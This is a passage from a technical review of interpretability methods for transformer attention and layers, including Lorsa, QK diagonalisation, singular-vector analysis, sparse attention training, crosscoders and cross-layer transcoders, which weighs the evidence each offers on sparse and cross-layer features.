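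Both figures depend on the 90% threshold. A Lorsa head that gets 88% of its output from one original head counts as spread over two. Averaging can also make a Lorsa head look shared between two original heads that never work together, for example if one supplies its output in English text and the other in computer code. Counting the original heads needed on each token would settle this. The method can give large, unstable coefficients when several Lorsa heads write in nearly the same direction.

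A correct count also doesn't show why the original heads share the work. One Lorsa head performs induction for the word "you", and it comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, both among the model's five most prominent induction heads. The two heads could simply duplicate each other, or they could specialise in different kinds of match, as two apparently similar induction heads in GPT-2 did.

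### How interpretable Lorsa heads are

Some Lorsa heads reproduce behaviours that researchers had already found in original heads, such as completing acronyms, continuing number sequences and discouraging the repetition of a name. Others perform narrower versions of these behaviours, such as induction only for surnames or only in Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, some Lorsa heads attend from all the later tokens in a sentence back to words on one subject, such as the presidency. He and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model's predictions on topic.

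The researchers also compared Lorsa heads with features from SAEs of the same size trained on the attention outputs of Pythia-160M. They showed GPT-4o eight texts that strongly activated a head or feature and asked it to write an explanation. GPT-4o then predicted the activations on eight other texts, four with high activations and four chosen at random. A similar test covered which earlier tokens contributed to the activation. Each comparison used 100 heads and 100 features.

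Over 24 comparisons with attention-output SAEs, two for each of the model's 12 layers, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. With a 5% significance threshold, one or two differences could appear by chance even if the methods were equally good. The result shows that Lorsa heads are about as easy to explain as SAE features. The comparison doesn't test whether features need several heads, because both methods allow features to span several heads.

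The two methods' errors also tended to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and to point in similar directions. Agreement between a Lorsa head and an SAE feature is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be.

### Reading 36 and 62

The most detailed Lorsa example comes from Llama-3.1-8B completing "36+62=". Three Lorsa heads bring information about each number to the final token. The researchers described these heads by measuring their activity over a 100-by-100 grid of possible sums.

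| Number in the prompt | First head | Second head | Third head | Only number that fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | last digit 2 | 62 |

No single Lorsa head identifies either number. The model seems to represent a number by several rough properties, which later layers can combine to identify it. This resembles superposition in that each signal is ambiguous alone. But these signals are Lorsa heads, and the example doesn't show how many of the original attention heads contribute to each one.

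The individual heads are less simple than they appear in the table. The head that responds when the second number of an addition ends in 2 also responds in a subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in a multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. A head with one output direction can therefore follow a different rule in each context. It may have several functions, or one general function that the researchers haven't yet described.

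### Results that others can check

All the MTC results come from an 18-layer Anthropic model that the company has not identified or released. Jermyn and colleagues presented the results as preliminary, and other researchers can't inspect the one-head features or measure how often they connect unrelated tokens. By contrast, He and colleagues used open models and released their code and the trained Lorsa weights, so others can check the finding that half of Lorsa heads draw on several original heads by recounting with a different threshold or token by token.

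He and colleagues have since published their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In the abstract, they now also report "subtoken induction heads", which match characters rather than whole tokens, and an early attempt to replace every part of a toy transformer with sparse components.

The group has also combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could use one to trace computations in the open model Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can see which earlier tokens activate a Lorsa head and which pairs of features make it attend to them. Judging by the names of the released modules, each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active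 at a time.

These releases extend Lorsa to another model but don't repeat Anthropic's comparison between one-head and unrestricted features, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication of it. Pythia-160M would be a good model to try it on. An MTC needs only the residual stream and the original attention patterns, which are available for any open model. Researchers could train the one-head, positive-only and unrestricted versions on Pythia-160M, then check whether the MTC features that need several heads match the Lorsa heads that draw on several.

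Luger and colleagues suggest starting even smaller, by applying all these methods to a few early-layer heads that people already understand from inspection. Testing a replacement layer on a head with three known functions would show whether the layer separates them correctly or adds new divisions. Planting slightly different copies of such a head in a small model would then show how much of a two- to fourfold increase in L0 can come from duplication alone.

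## Evidence on why a head attends where it does

Attention-output dictionaries and Multitoken Transcoders take a head's attention pattern as given, so they can't explain the pattern, which is often what needs explaining. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, most of the interesting computation is in choosing which answer to attend to. If the toy theory also applies to this choice, each attention score should depend on only a few of the very many possible matches between query features and key features.

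An attention score is the sum of all these matches plus some bias terms. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, how strongly two features interact in a head depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text.

A dictionary with 24,576 features has about 604 million feature pairs for every head. If 50 features are active at each of two tokens, 2,500 pairs contribute to the attention score. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a few of them dominate, and a sum of 2,500 small terms would be accurate but explain very little.

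### Tracing scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues applied this expansion to Claude Haiku 3.5, using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. For a given head and pair of tokens, they ranked the terms by size, including those from the biases and from the part of the stream that the autoencoders did not reconstruct.

One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried the name forward combined two rules, attending to any name and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only the input to these heads' QK circuits, the model predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally".

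To get this effect, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspected that later heads normally start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, so much of the apparent sharing between heads in this case may be later heads backing up earlier ones.

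In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important heads responded to features that marked an answer as correct. Part of the attention score came from a query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Signs that the model had to pick an option strengthened this tendency. Adding the correct-answer features to a wrong option and weakening them on the right one shifted the model's choice.

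A prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why the rank of these interactions matters. After the second "Aunt Mary", two kinds of match contributed to the attention on "Sue".

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

A single rank-1 match multiplies one total for the query by one total for the key, so if it made both strong cells strong, it would make the other two strong as well. This table therefore needs a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues called even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since several other matches also contributed.

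These cases are good evidence that the leading terms make sense and affect the model's behaviour. But they come from single prompts, so they don't establish how many terms a typical score needs. They also explain scores rather than attention patterns. A researcher still has to inspect the other tokens' scores by hand to find out which ones drew attention away from "Sue".

### QK diagonalisation

Jermyn and colleagues set a harder test a few months earlier. Instead of expanding a score in features that a dictionary had already found, they tried to learn features that would reproduce the whole attention pattern. They called the method QK diagonalisation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

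1. One encoder turns the head's query vector at token i into a list of feature strengths a₁(i), a₂(i) and so on. A separate encoder turns the key vector at token j into a list b₁(j), b₂(j) and so on.
2. The first query feature can interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on. In a table of all possible pairs, only the diagonal counts.
3. The method adds up the products to get a score, Σ_f a_f(i) b_f(j), and applies a softmax to the scores of all the tokens.
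4. Training reduces the squared difference between this pattern and the head's true one, with penalties that keep most features inactive.

Suppose one query feature detects that the current token is "Harry", and its partner detects that the previous token was "Harry". If the query feature has a strength of 3 at the current token and its partner has a strength of 2 at an earlier "Potter", then "Potter" gets a score of 3 × 2 = 6. If the only other token has a score of 1, "Potter" receives 99% of the attention. Features for other names stay at zero.

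Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. A 64-dimensional head already computes its score as a sum of 64 products, one for each dimension, so a description that uses 64 features at a time would be no simpler than the head. An error of 0.25 is fairly lenient, since it leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained.

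They struggled to find a version that met both conditions. In almost every version, removing all but about a thousand induction features barely changed the error. When the dictionary covered a single head, the other features were almost always inactive. When it covered all the heads in a layer, the other features stayed active but tended to cancel out, with half of them raising scores and half lowering them. Larger dictionaries were no more accurate at the same L0, whereas larger autoencoders are normally more accurate.

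The induction features were mostly easy to interpret. Some handled surnames, some handled syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others handled words for directions. They far outnumbered the 64 or 128 dimensions of a typical head, as the toy theory would predict. Their number didn't depend on the size of the dictionary, so it is more informative than most counts of dictionary entries, although many of the features may still be parts of one general copying rule.

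### Wide features or poor training

Jermyn and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor fit. Either no reasonable number of rank-1 features can reproduce attention patterns, or the training had gone wrong. They thought the first was more likely and began work on "high-rank" features, in which each side of a match is a short list of numbers instead of a single number.

A head that compares days of the week shows why this might be necessary. Suppose that the model arranges the seven days in a circle and that the head prefers days close to the current one. For days at angles α and β, a suitable score is

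cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β

This score is the sum of two products, but neither product means anything alone, and rotating the axes would give a different pair that works just as well. One two-dimensional feature describes the rule completely, but a dictionary of rank-1 features whose strengths can't be negative would need several overlapping entries, with more than one active at a time.

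Experiments with Lorsa, the replacement layer with thousands of one-dimensional outputs, seem to support this explanation. He and colleagues varied the dimension of its QK circuits on Pythia-160M and found that accuracy fell sharply when the circuits had fewer than the original heads' 64 dimensions, with texts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. They kept the total number of parameters fixed, so Lorsa had more circuits when they were narrower, but the extra circuits did not make up for the loss. He and colleagues suggested that the QK circuits of attention features may be multidimensional.

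However, a Lorsa head can need a wide QK circuit even if every feature in it has rank 1. Each Lorsa head applies its own softmax, so several narrow heads cannot add their scores beforehand, as the features in QK diagonalisation do. He and colleagues mention induction as a possible example. An induction head that matches any of a thousand words depends on many directions in total, but only one match might be active at a time. The Lorsa result shows that a useful attention pattern depends on many directions, but not that any single match does.

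The dictionary also kept features that cancel out, which is direct evidence of a training problem. These features add to the sparsity penalty without improving accuracy, so a well-trained dictionary should drop them. Their presence suggests that training had not found the best solution available even to rank-1 features. A simple check would be to build an artificial head from known rank-1 matches and see whether the method recovers them.

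A third possibility is that the diagonal rule is too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues also use rank-1 pieces, but they split the query and key matrices separately and let any query piece interact with any key piece. If W_Q is a sum of pieces u_c v_cᵀ and W_K is a sum of pieces u′_d v′_dᵀ, the score for streams r and t is

s = Σ_c,d (v_c·r) (u_c·u′_d) (v′_d·t)

The middle factor is the fixed strength of the interaction between the two pieces. Calculating it for each head from that head's own dimensions gives one strength per head, so a single pair of pieces can describe behaviour shared by several heads.

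In their four-layer model, one query piece responds to some forms of the verb "to be" and interacts with two key pieces. With the first, it detects "it" followed by one of these forms, which helps distinguish sentences like "it is raining" from sentences like "there is a problem". With the second, it does mostly the same thing. The query piece for recent tokens also interacted with two key pieces. QK diagonalisation would have to store such a query feature once for each key piece, which raises L0 even though every match has rank 1.

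In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use contrasts in how queries and keys vary together, without training a dictionary, to find small subspaces in which a match produces a high score. In large language models, they found subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (keeping track of which items in a text belong together). These components have low rank but can span more than one direction, so they fall between the rank-1 features that failed and a description of the whole head.

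### Singular vectors that match features

Every QK circuit has an exact diagonal description that needs no training. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, writes it as

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The vectors uₖ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors vₖ. There are at most d_head pairs, and the singular value σₖ measures the strength of each. The attention score is Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·r)(vₖ·t). Every matrix has such a decomposition, so its directions need not mean anything. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* nevertheless reports that these directions often match the features a head uses.

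In the paper's toy model, the researchers trained a head together with the 2022 autoencoder and knew both the features and the weights. When the head had to respond to one pair of features, training produced a QK circuit with a single large singular value, and its two directions matched the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of decreasing importance. All 20 pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of importance. In a run with four pairs, the directions settled one after another, starting with the most important pair.

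The theory explains the case with one relevant pair, x and y. If X is the matrix whose columns are all the query-side features, and Y is the same for the key side, the best QK circuit has rank 1 and its directions are proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x and (YYᵀ)⁻¹y

When the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors point exactly along x and y. When the features are concentrated in some directions, the singular vectors tilt away from those directions.

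A further theorem covers slightly uneven features, but real features are much more uneven than it allows. On the paper's measure of unevenness, the theorem gives no guarantee above about 0.2 if both sides are equally uneven, while dictionary features in GPT-2 Small range from 10 to 55, depending on the layer. The evidence for such uneven features comes from experiments. With fixed features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the toy head's singular vectors still had an average cosine similarity above 0.75 with the right features, or an angle of less than about 41 degrees.

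The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tests a consequence of alignment. The researchers take the attention score of the attended token, subtract the average score of the other tokens, and split the difference among the head's singular vectors. If the vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few of the vectors should account for most of the difference.

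In the toy model, inputs with one relevant pair of features produce one large term, while inputs with no relevant pair produce terms spread over many singular vectors. The control with no relevant pair exists only for the toy model, where the experimenter can choose inputs without the relevant features.

The researchers tested Pythia-160M on a single prompt, in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew, and examined twelve heads that earlier work had linked to this kind of task. The terms became more concentrated during training, and by the end one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reconstruct the difference. In GPT-2, similarly few were enough for most heads over 128 prompts. As a control on Pythia, the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values unchanged. The concentration disappeared, so a few large singular values alone can't explain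 it. Many of the largest terms also belonged to small singular values.

The count of one to four makes the description look simpler than it is. It is the smallest number of terms that add up to at least the full difference, and negative terms shrink that difference. For example, the terms 5, 4, 3, −2 and −6 sum to 4, so the count is one because the first term alone exceeds 4, although all five terms are large. A second measure, which uses the terms' absolute sizes, also fell during training, so the trend doesn't depend on this cancellation.

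This finding is compatible with the failure of QK diagonalisation, which had to reproduce entire patterns with one dictionary. The singular-vector test looked only at tokens where a head was doing a known job, and picked out the largest terms afterwards. A head could use three directions for one pair of tokens and a different three for another.

Singular vectors also cannot show that a head holds more features than it has dimensions, because they are perpendicular and each head in these models has at most 64 pairs of them. A thousand induction features could not each have their own singular vector. Three large terms might reflect three features, or one feature spread across three directions.

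*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) traces attention to low-dimensional signals that tokens carry. It also reports that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. This shows that the heads respond to the same signal, but redundant heads would do so too.

### Rules with exceptions

The methods described so far search for matches that raise a score. Friedman and colleagues also searched for matches that keep an output feature off. They used the separate dictionaries they had trained on each head of GPT-2 Small and described each output feature with three kinds of rule.

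| Rule | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | "If" earlier and "then" now switch the feature on | About 100 such rules describe a majority of features well |
| Absence | "://" earlier and "com" now switch it on, unless "twitter" has appeared | More than a quarter of features in the first layer, and more in higher layers |
| Counting | The feature grows stronger as "games" is repeated | A few examples |

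These figures are shares of dictionary features, and the researchers did not work out how many heads each kind of rule explains. The figure for absence rules is also rough, since it comes from checking only the strongest match for each feature. The paper's introduction gives the share in the first layer as more than a third.

Absence rules depend on competition between tokens. In the web address example, "com" matches "twitter" even more strongly than it matches "://", and what the head copies from "twitter" does not activate the feature, so no negative match is needed. Suppose that "://" has a score of 4 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The head gives "://" 85% of its attention. If "twitter" also appears, with a score of 5, the share of "://" falls to 26%, although its own score hasn't changed. A complete list of the feature pairs behind the score for "://" would therefore not explain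 why the feature switched off.

Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding distracting words to the start of texts that activated a feature. This lowered the activation, and each extra copy of a distracting word lowered it further. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that fit a skip-gram rule also contained a distracting word.

The skip-gram results are weaker support for sparse attention than they first appear. The rules had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts rarely come close to matching a rule, so a rule that is far too broad can still score well. A hundred rules are also few compared with the 604 million possible pairs, but still too many for a person to keep in mind. The rules fit less well in higher layers.

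### Making attention sparse by further training

A model can be trained to have attention patterns that are easier to break into parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every link between two tokens in every head. Each gate is either open or closed, and a stronger match between query and key makes it more likely to be open. Training reduces the expected number of open gates through a penalty, which weakens whenever the model's loss rises above a chosen target.

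| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the extra training | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A 64-token text has 2,080 possible links per head, counting each token's link to itself, and an average GPT-2 head keeps about five of them. Explaining 90% of the behaviour on one copying prompt took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse one. Across the tasks the researchers tried, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

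The gates also let heads copy nothing. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to almost zero in the later layers, as one would expect if ordinary heads use that token to absorb unneeded attention weight.

Sparse attention makes feature-level explanations shorter too. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", links in five heads of the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the prediction "small". In the original model, it took more than 40 heads to reach the same share. The sparse model's keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude with a French version of the task, where weakening the features for "opposite" made the model predict synonyms of "small".

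But the sparse GPT-2 is only partly a simplified copy of the original. On two tasks, about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models, but the individual links matched much less well. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* found that only 5% to 10% of the sparse model's links were among the strongest in the corresponding original head, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. The researchers did not aim to preserve the original circuits, and concluded that training had reorganised the computation as well as removing unimportant links.

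The sparse models show that a transformer can predict text almost as well with very few links between tokens, but they are weak evidence that the original attention patterns were sums of a few sparse features. Testing QK diagonalisation on them could still help explain why the method failed, because a sparse pattern should be easier to reproduce. If rank-1 features also failed on the sparse GPT-2, diffuse attention in the original model could not be the main cause.

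## Evidence on whether layers compute features jointly

Dictionaries trained on many layers at once usually describe a model with far fewer features than separate dictionaries for each layer do. Joint computation would produce this reduction, but so would features that the residual stream copies from one layer to the next. A result is therefore evidence of joint computation only if copying alone would not produce it.

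### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. Write aˡ for the activations of layer l at one token. The crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b)

âˡ = Dˡz + cˡ

Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eˡ and decoder matrix Dˡ, but all the layers share one list of feature strengths, z. A feature can therefore point in a different direction at each layer and still count as one feature, because it is active on the same inputs. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues treated a feature as the same across layers only if its direction stayed the same.

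Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖Dᵢˡ‖

where Dᵢˡ is the direction of feature i at layer l. The right-hand part is the sparsity penalty. A feature with directions of length 1 at two layers costs 2 for each unit of strength, the same as two features with one direction each. The designers could instead have joined the two directions into one long vector, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. That would have given features a discount for spanning layers. They chose the plain sum, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders and is better at revealing features that belong to particular layers.

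The basic crosscoder is "acausal" because a feature can use activations from layer 15 to help reconstruct those of layer 3. Other variants don't allow features to use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones.

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature helps rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

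### Results on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its features has weights at all 18 layers, so it takes more computation to train. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder took about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

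The crosscoder's advantage was largest when the researchers counted active features over the whole model. This is expected, because a feature that persists across layers counts only once in a crosscoder. The researchers took the lower loss as a sign of redundancy between layers, but persistence alone could produce that redundancy.

Lindsey and colleagues then measured the length of each feature's direction at each layer. Most features peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they were still sizeable at most layers. They cautioned that the gradual rise fits amplification as well as joint computation. The gradual decay may simply come from rescaling each layer's activations to a comparable size before training. If the residual stream doubles in size while a carried feature keeps its strength, the feature's rescaled length halves, even though no layer has removed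 any of it.

Feature directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where a feature was strong. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the residual stream does not just carry these features passively. In another experiment, they trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before one MLP layer and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups, present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features present in both, the direction before the MLP was only weakly related to the direction in its output. This fits the researchers' suspicion that MLPs rewrite already computed features in new directions, which could explain the drift.

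The researchers also limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved fairly steadily. If most of the benefit came from features that two or three adjacent layers compute together, the improvement should have slowed once the window was wide enough to hold them. The steady gain suggests that features persist over long stretches of the model, although adjacent layers could still have computed some of them jointly at the start.

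### One dictionary for two attention layers

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues ran a similar test on attention. They trained one dictionary on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4 of an 18-layer model, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. (A value vector is what a head would copy from a token if it attended there.) At the same error, the joint dictionary needed roughly half the combined L0 of the two separate ones. Jermyn and colleagues considered this significant evidence of cross-layer attention representations.

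However, duplication alone could halve the count. Suppose that 40 features are active in each layer at a typical token.

| Active features common to both layers | L0 of the two separate dictionaries | L0 of the joint dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 |

If the two layers contain exactly the same features, the joint dictionary needs half as many entries as the two separate dictionaries combined. The same is true if each feature has one part in each layer, since it takes one entry in each separate dictionary and one in the joint dictionary. The halved L0 therefore doesn't show whether the layers contain copies of the same features or different parts of them.

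There are also reasons to expect many copies here. The researchers picked layers 4 and 10 because these layers had the clearest induction heads, which copy similar information. A head computes its value vectors from the residual stream before moving information between tokens, so the heads in both layers may be reading the same persistent features.

The way the researchers combined the errors may also have exaggerated the gain. They added the normalised errors of the two separate dictionaries and divided by √2. If each error is a share of variance and the layers vary equally, the combined error is the average, so the sum should be divided by 2. With an error of 0.2 in each layer, the average is 0.2 but the √2 formula gives 0.28, so a joint dictionary no better than the separate pair would appear to have 29% less error. Jermyn and colleagues reported that at equal L0 the joint dictionary's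 error was "roughly 0.3 better". If that is a proportion, the formula could account for nearly all of it. If it is an absolute difference, the formula could account for all of it only if the errors were very high, around 0.7. The formula would also exaggerate the halving of L0, because the separate dictionaries would need extra active features to bring their inflated error down to the joint dictionary's.

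The same team also tried cross-layer dictionaries for attention outputs, which improved accuracy at a given L0 and made diagrams of the model's computation somewhat simpler. They called this "some evidence" of cross-layer representations, but copies of the same feature in several layers would again produce these improvements.

### Writing to eight layers and reading from two

*fmxcoders* examines how many layers a crosscoder feature depends on. The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and measured each feature's spread across layers in two ways.

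Norm coherence is the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder directions over all layers, divided by the largest length. Functional coherence uses the encoder instead. The researchers set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, recorded the average relative change in the feature's activation, and repeated this for each layer. They then divided the sum of the changes by the largest change. Both measures range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to the number of layers, when all contribute equally.

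The table shows a made-up feature in a four-layer crosscoder, with a normal activation of 10.

| Layer | Length of decoder direction | Activation with this layer silenced | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

The feature's norm coherence is 3.6 / 1.0 = 3.6, so it seems to span nearly all four layers. But its functional coherence is 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25, so its activation depends almost entirely on layer 2.

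The trained crosscoders showed the same contrast. Norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. *fmxcoders* concludes that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features.

Persistence alone could explain both numbers. If the residual stream carries a feature unchanged through eight layers, the decoder has to write it at all eight, but the encoder can read it from any one. For the same language model, a crosscoder that reads the feature only from the third layer gives it a functional coherence of 1, while one that takes an eighth of its reading from each layer gives it a functional coherence of 8.

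Low functional coherence doesn't rule out joint computation either. An encoder can read a finished feature from a single layer even if several layers computed it. The test silences layers only in the crosscoder's input, not in the language model, so it can't show which layers the model needed to compute the feature.

### Shared weights and masked layers

*fmxcoders* also proposes a modified crosscoder with two changes. The first is to build the weights for all layers from shared parts. A standard crosscoder learns each feature's directions at the eight layers independently. In the simpler version of the new design, the encoder weight from activation j at layer l to feature i is

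E(j, i, l) = Σᵣ W(j, r) U(i, r) V(l, r)

Each shared part r has a direction in activation space, given by W, and a pattern of strengths over the layers, given by V. U determines how much of each part a feature uses. With 5,866 parts for GPT-2 Small, the encoder has about 101 million parameters, as many as in a standard crosscoder. The paper's main results use a more flexible version that lets the same layer pattern act differently for different features.

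The other change is layer masking. During training, each layer's input activations have a 5% chance of being set to zero for any given token, and the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers.

The next table gives each method's F1 score, followed by its mean squared error. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well a single feature picks out one class of texts, averaged over six classification tasks. The mean squared errors are comparable only within a row.

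| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7; 0.53 | 67.6; 0.64 | 78.3; 0.32 | 73.5; 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0; 0.03 | 47.4; 0.05 | 74.3; 0.03 | 68.1; 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6; 0.22 | 47.0; 0.31 | 78.4; 0.22 | 71.2; 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8; 1.58 | 51.2; 3.29 | 81.9; 2.03 | 73.0; 2.07 |

Sharing weights raised the F1 score by 11 to 31 points over a standard crosscoder and cut the error by roughly 30% to 50%. Masking then lowered the F1 score by 5 to 9 points but roughly doubled functional coherence. Further tests on Pythia-410M showed that the better probing and lower error come from the shared weights, while the higher coherence comes from masking. Functional coherence rose from about 2 without masking to about 4 when each layer had a 10% chance of being masked, while probing worked best without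 masking. Shrinking the shared weights to an eighth of their size increased the error but barely affected coherence.

### Why masking favours duplicates

Masking encourages a crosscoder to read the same information from several layers. If all eight layers carry a feature of strength 1 and the encoder reads it from only one, masking hides the feature on 5% of tokens, so the average squared error in its strength is 0.05. If the encoder instead reads an eighth of the strength from each layer, masking one layer lowers the estimate only to 0.875, and the average squared error falls to about 0.008. Training should therefore push the encoder towards reading evenly from all layers, which gives the highest possible functional coherence.

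If the encoder can recognise a feature only by combining two layers, masking either layer hides the feature, which happens on 9.75% of tokens. Masking therefore discourages features made of complementary parts, the kind that joint computation would produce if each layer's contribution were visible separately. The rise in coherence is largely what the training was designed to produce, and it would occur even in a model whose layers never computed anything jointly.

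Masking alone did not raise coherence in a standard crosscoder. *fmxcoders* suggests that with independent weights, masking can only adjust the layers a feature already uses, whereas with shared weights it can add other layers. This explains how the encoder learns to read a feature from more layers, but that spread is still a property of the encoder.

Functional coherence also doesn't measure how strongly a feature depends on the layers. A feature's coherence is 8 whether silencing any one layer changes its activation by 1% or by 50%.

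GPT-4o-mini judged that the modified crosscoder had 3 to 13 times as many features with a shared meaning as the standard crosscoder. In Gemma, features for US states or verbs of advocacy had functional coherence near 7, while features for digits or closing brackets scored 1. Reading a noisy feature from several layers may simply give a cleaner estimate, even if every layer holds a copy of it. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the shared weights, because the judge compared only the masked version with the standard one.

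### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders trained on the residual stream describe what is present at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes what the MLPs add, which is closer to the question of who computed a feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Write xᵏ for the residual stream at layer k and yˡ for the output of the MLP at layer l. The features and the predicted outputs are

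zᵏ = JumpReLU(Eᵏxᵏ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dᵏˡzᵏ

JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets positive values below a learned threshold to zero. Dᵏˡ contains the directions that features at layer k write to the output of layer l.

If neurons in layers 5 and 6 both respond to information that was in the residual stream before layer 5, one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can read that information at layer 5 and predict both contributions. Ordinary transcoders would need a feature for each layer. One CLT feature can also represent a layer 5 neuron and a layer 6 neuron that responds to the layer 5 neuron's output, because the CLT only has to predict what each MLP writes.

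Researchers use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to trace how a model answers a particular prompt. They replace the MLPs with CLT features, freeze the attention patterns, and add correction terms for the CLT's errors, so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues give example graphs built with ten million features.

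| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path from prompt to output | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score is the share of input to important parts of the graph that doesn't come from correction terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. A path traced back from the output ends if it reaches a correction term, because correction terms have no traced inputs.

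The CLT accounts for only slightly more of the influence at each step, so its shorter paths seem to explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If 78% of the influence is accounted for at each step back, 3.7 steps leave 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. At the CLT's 80%, 2.3 steps leave about 0.60. These results are close to the reported 0.37 and 0.61, although the path lengths and scores come with graphs for different prompts.

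At least some of the shortening comes from amplification. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in, the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT replaced all seven with features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the per-layer Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and that the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph did not show this mutual reinforcement. They wrote that if it also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful to the model.

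Draye, Palit and colleagues (*CLT-Forge*, 2026) have since trained CLTs outside Anthropic, on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The CLTs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. These results confirm that the method works on open models, but neither figure distinguishes joint computation from amplification.

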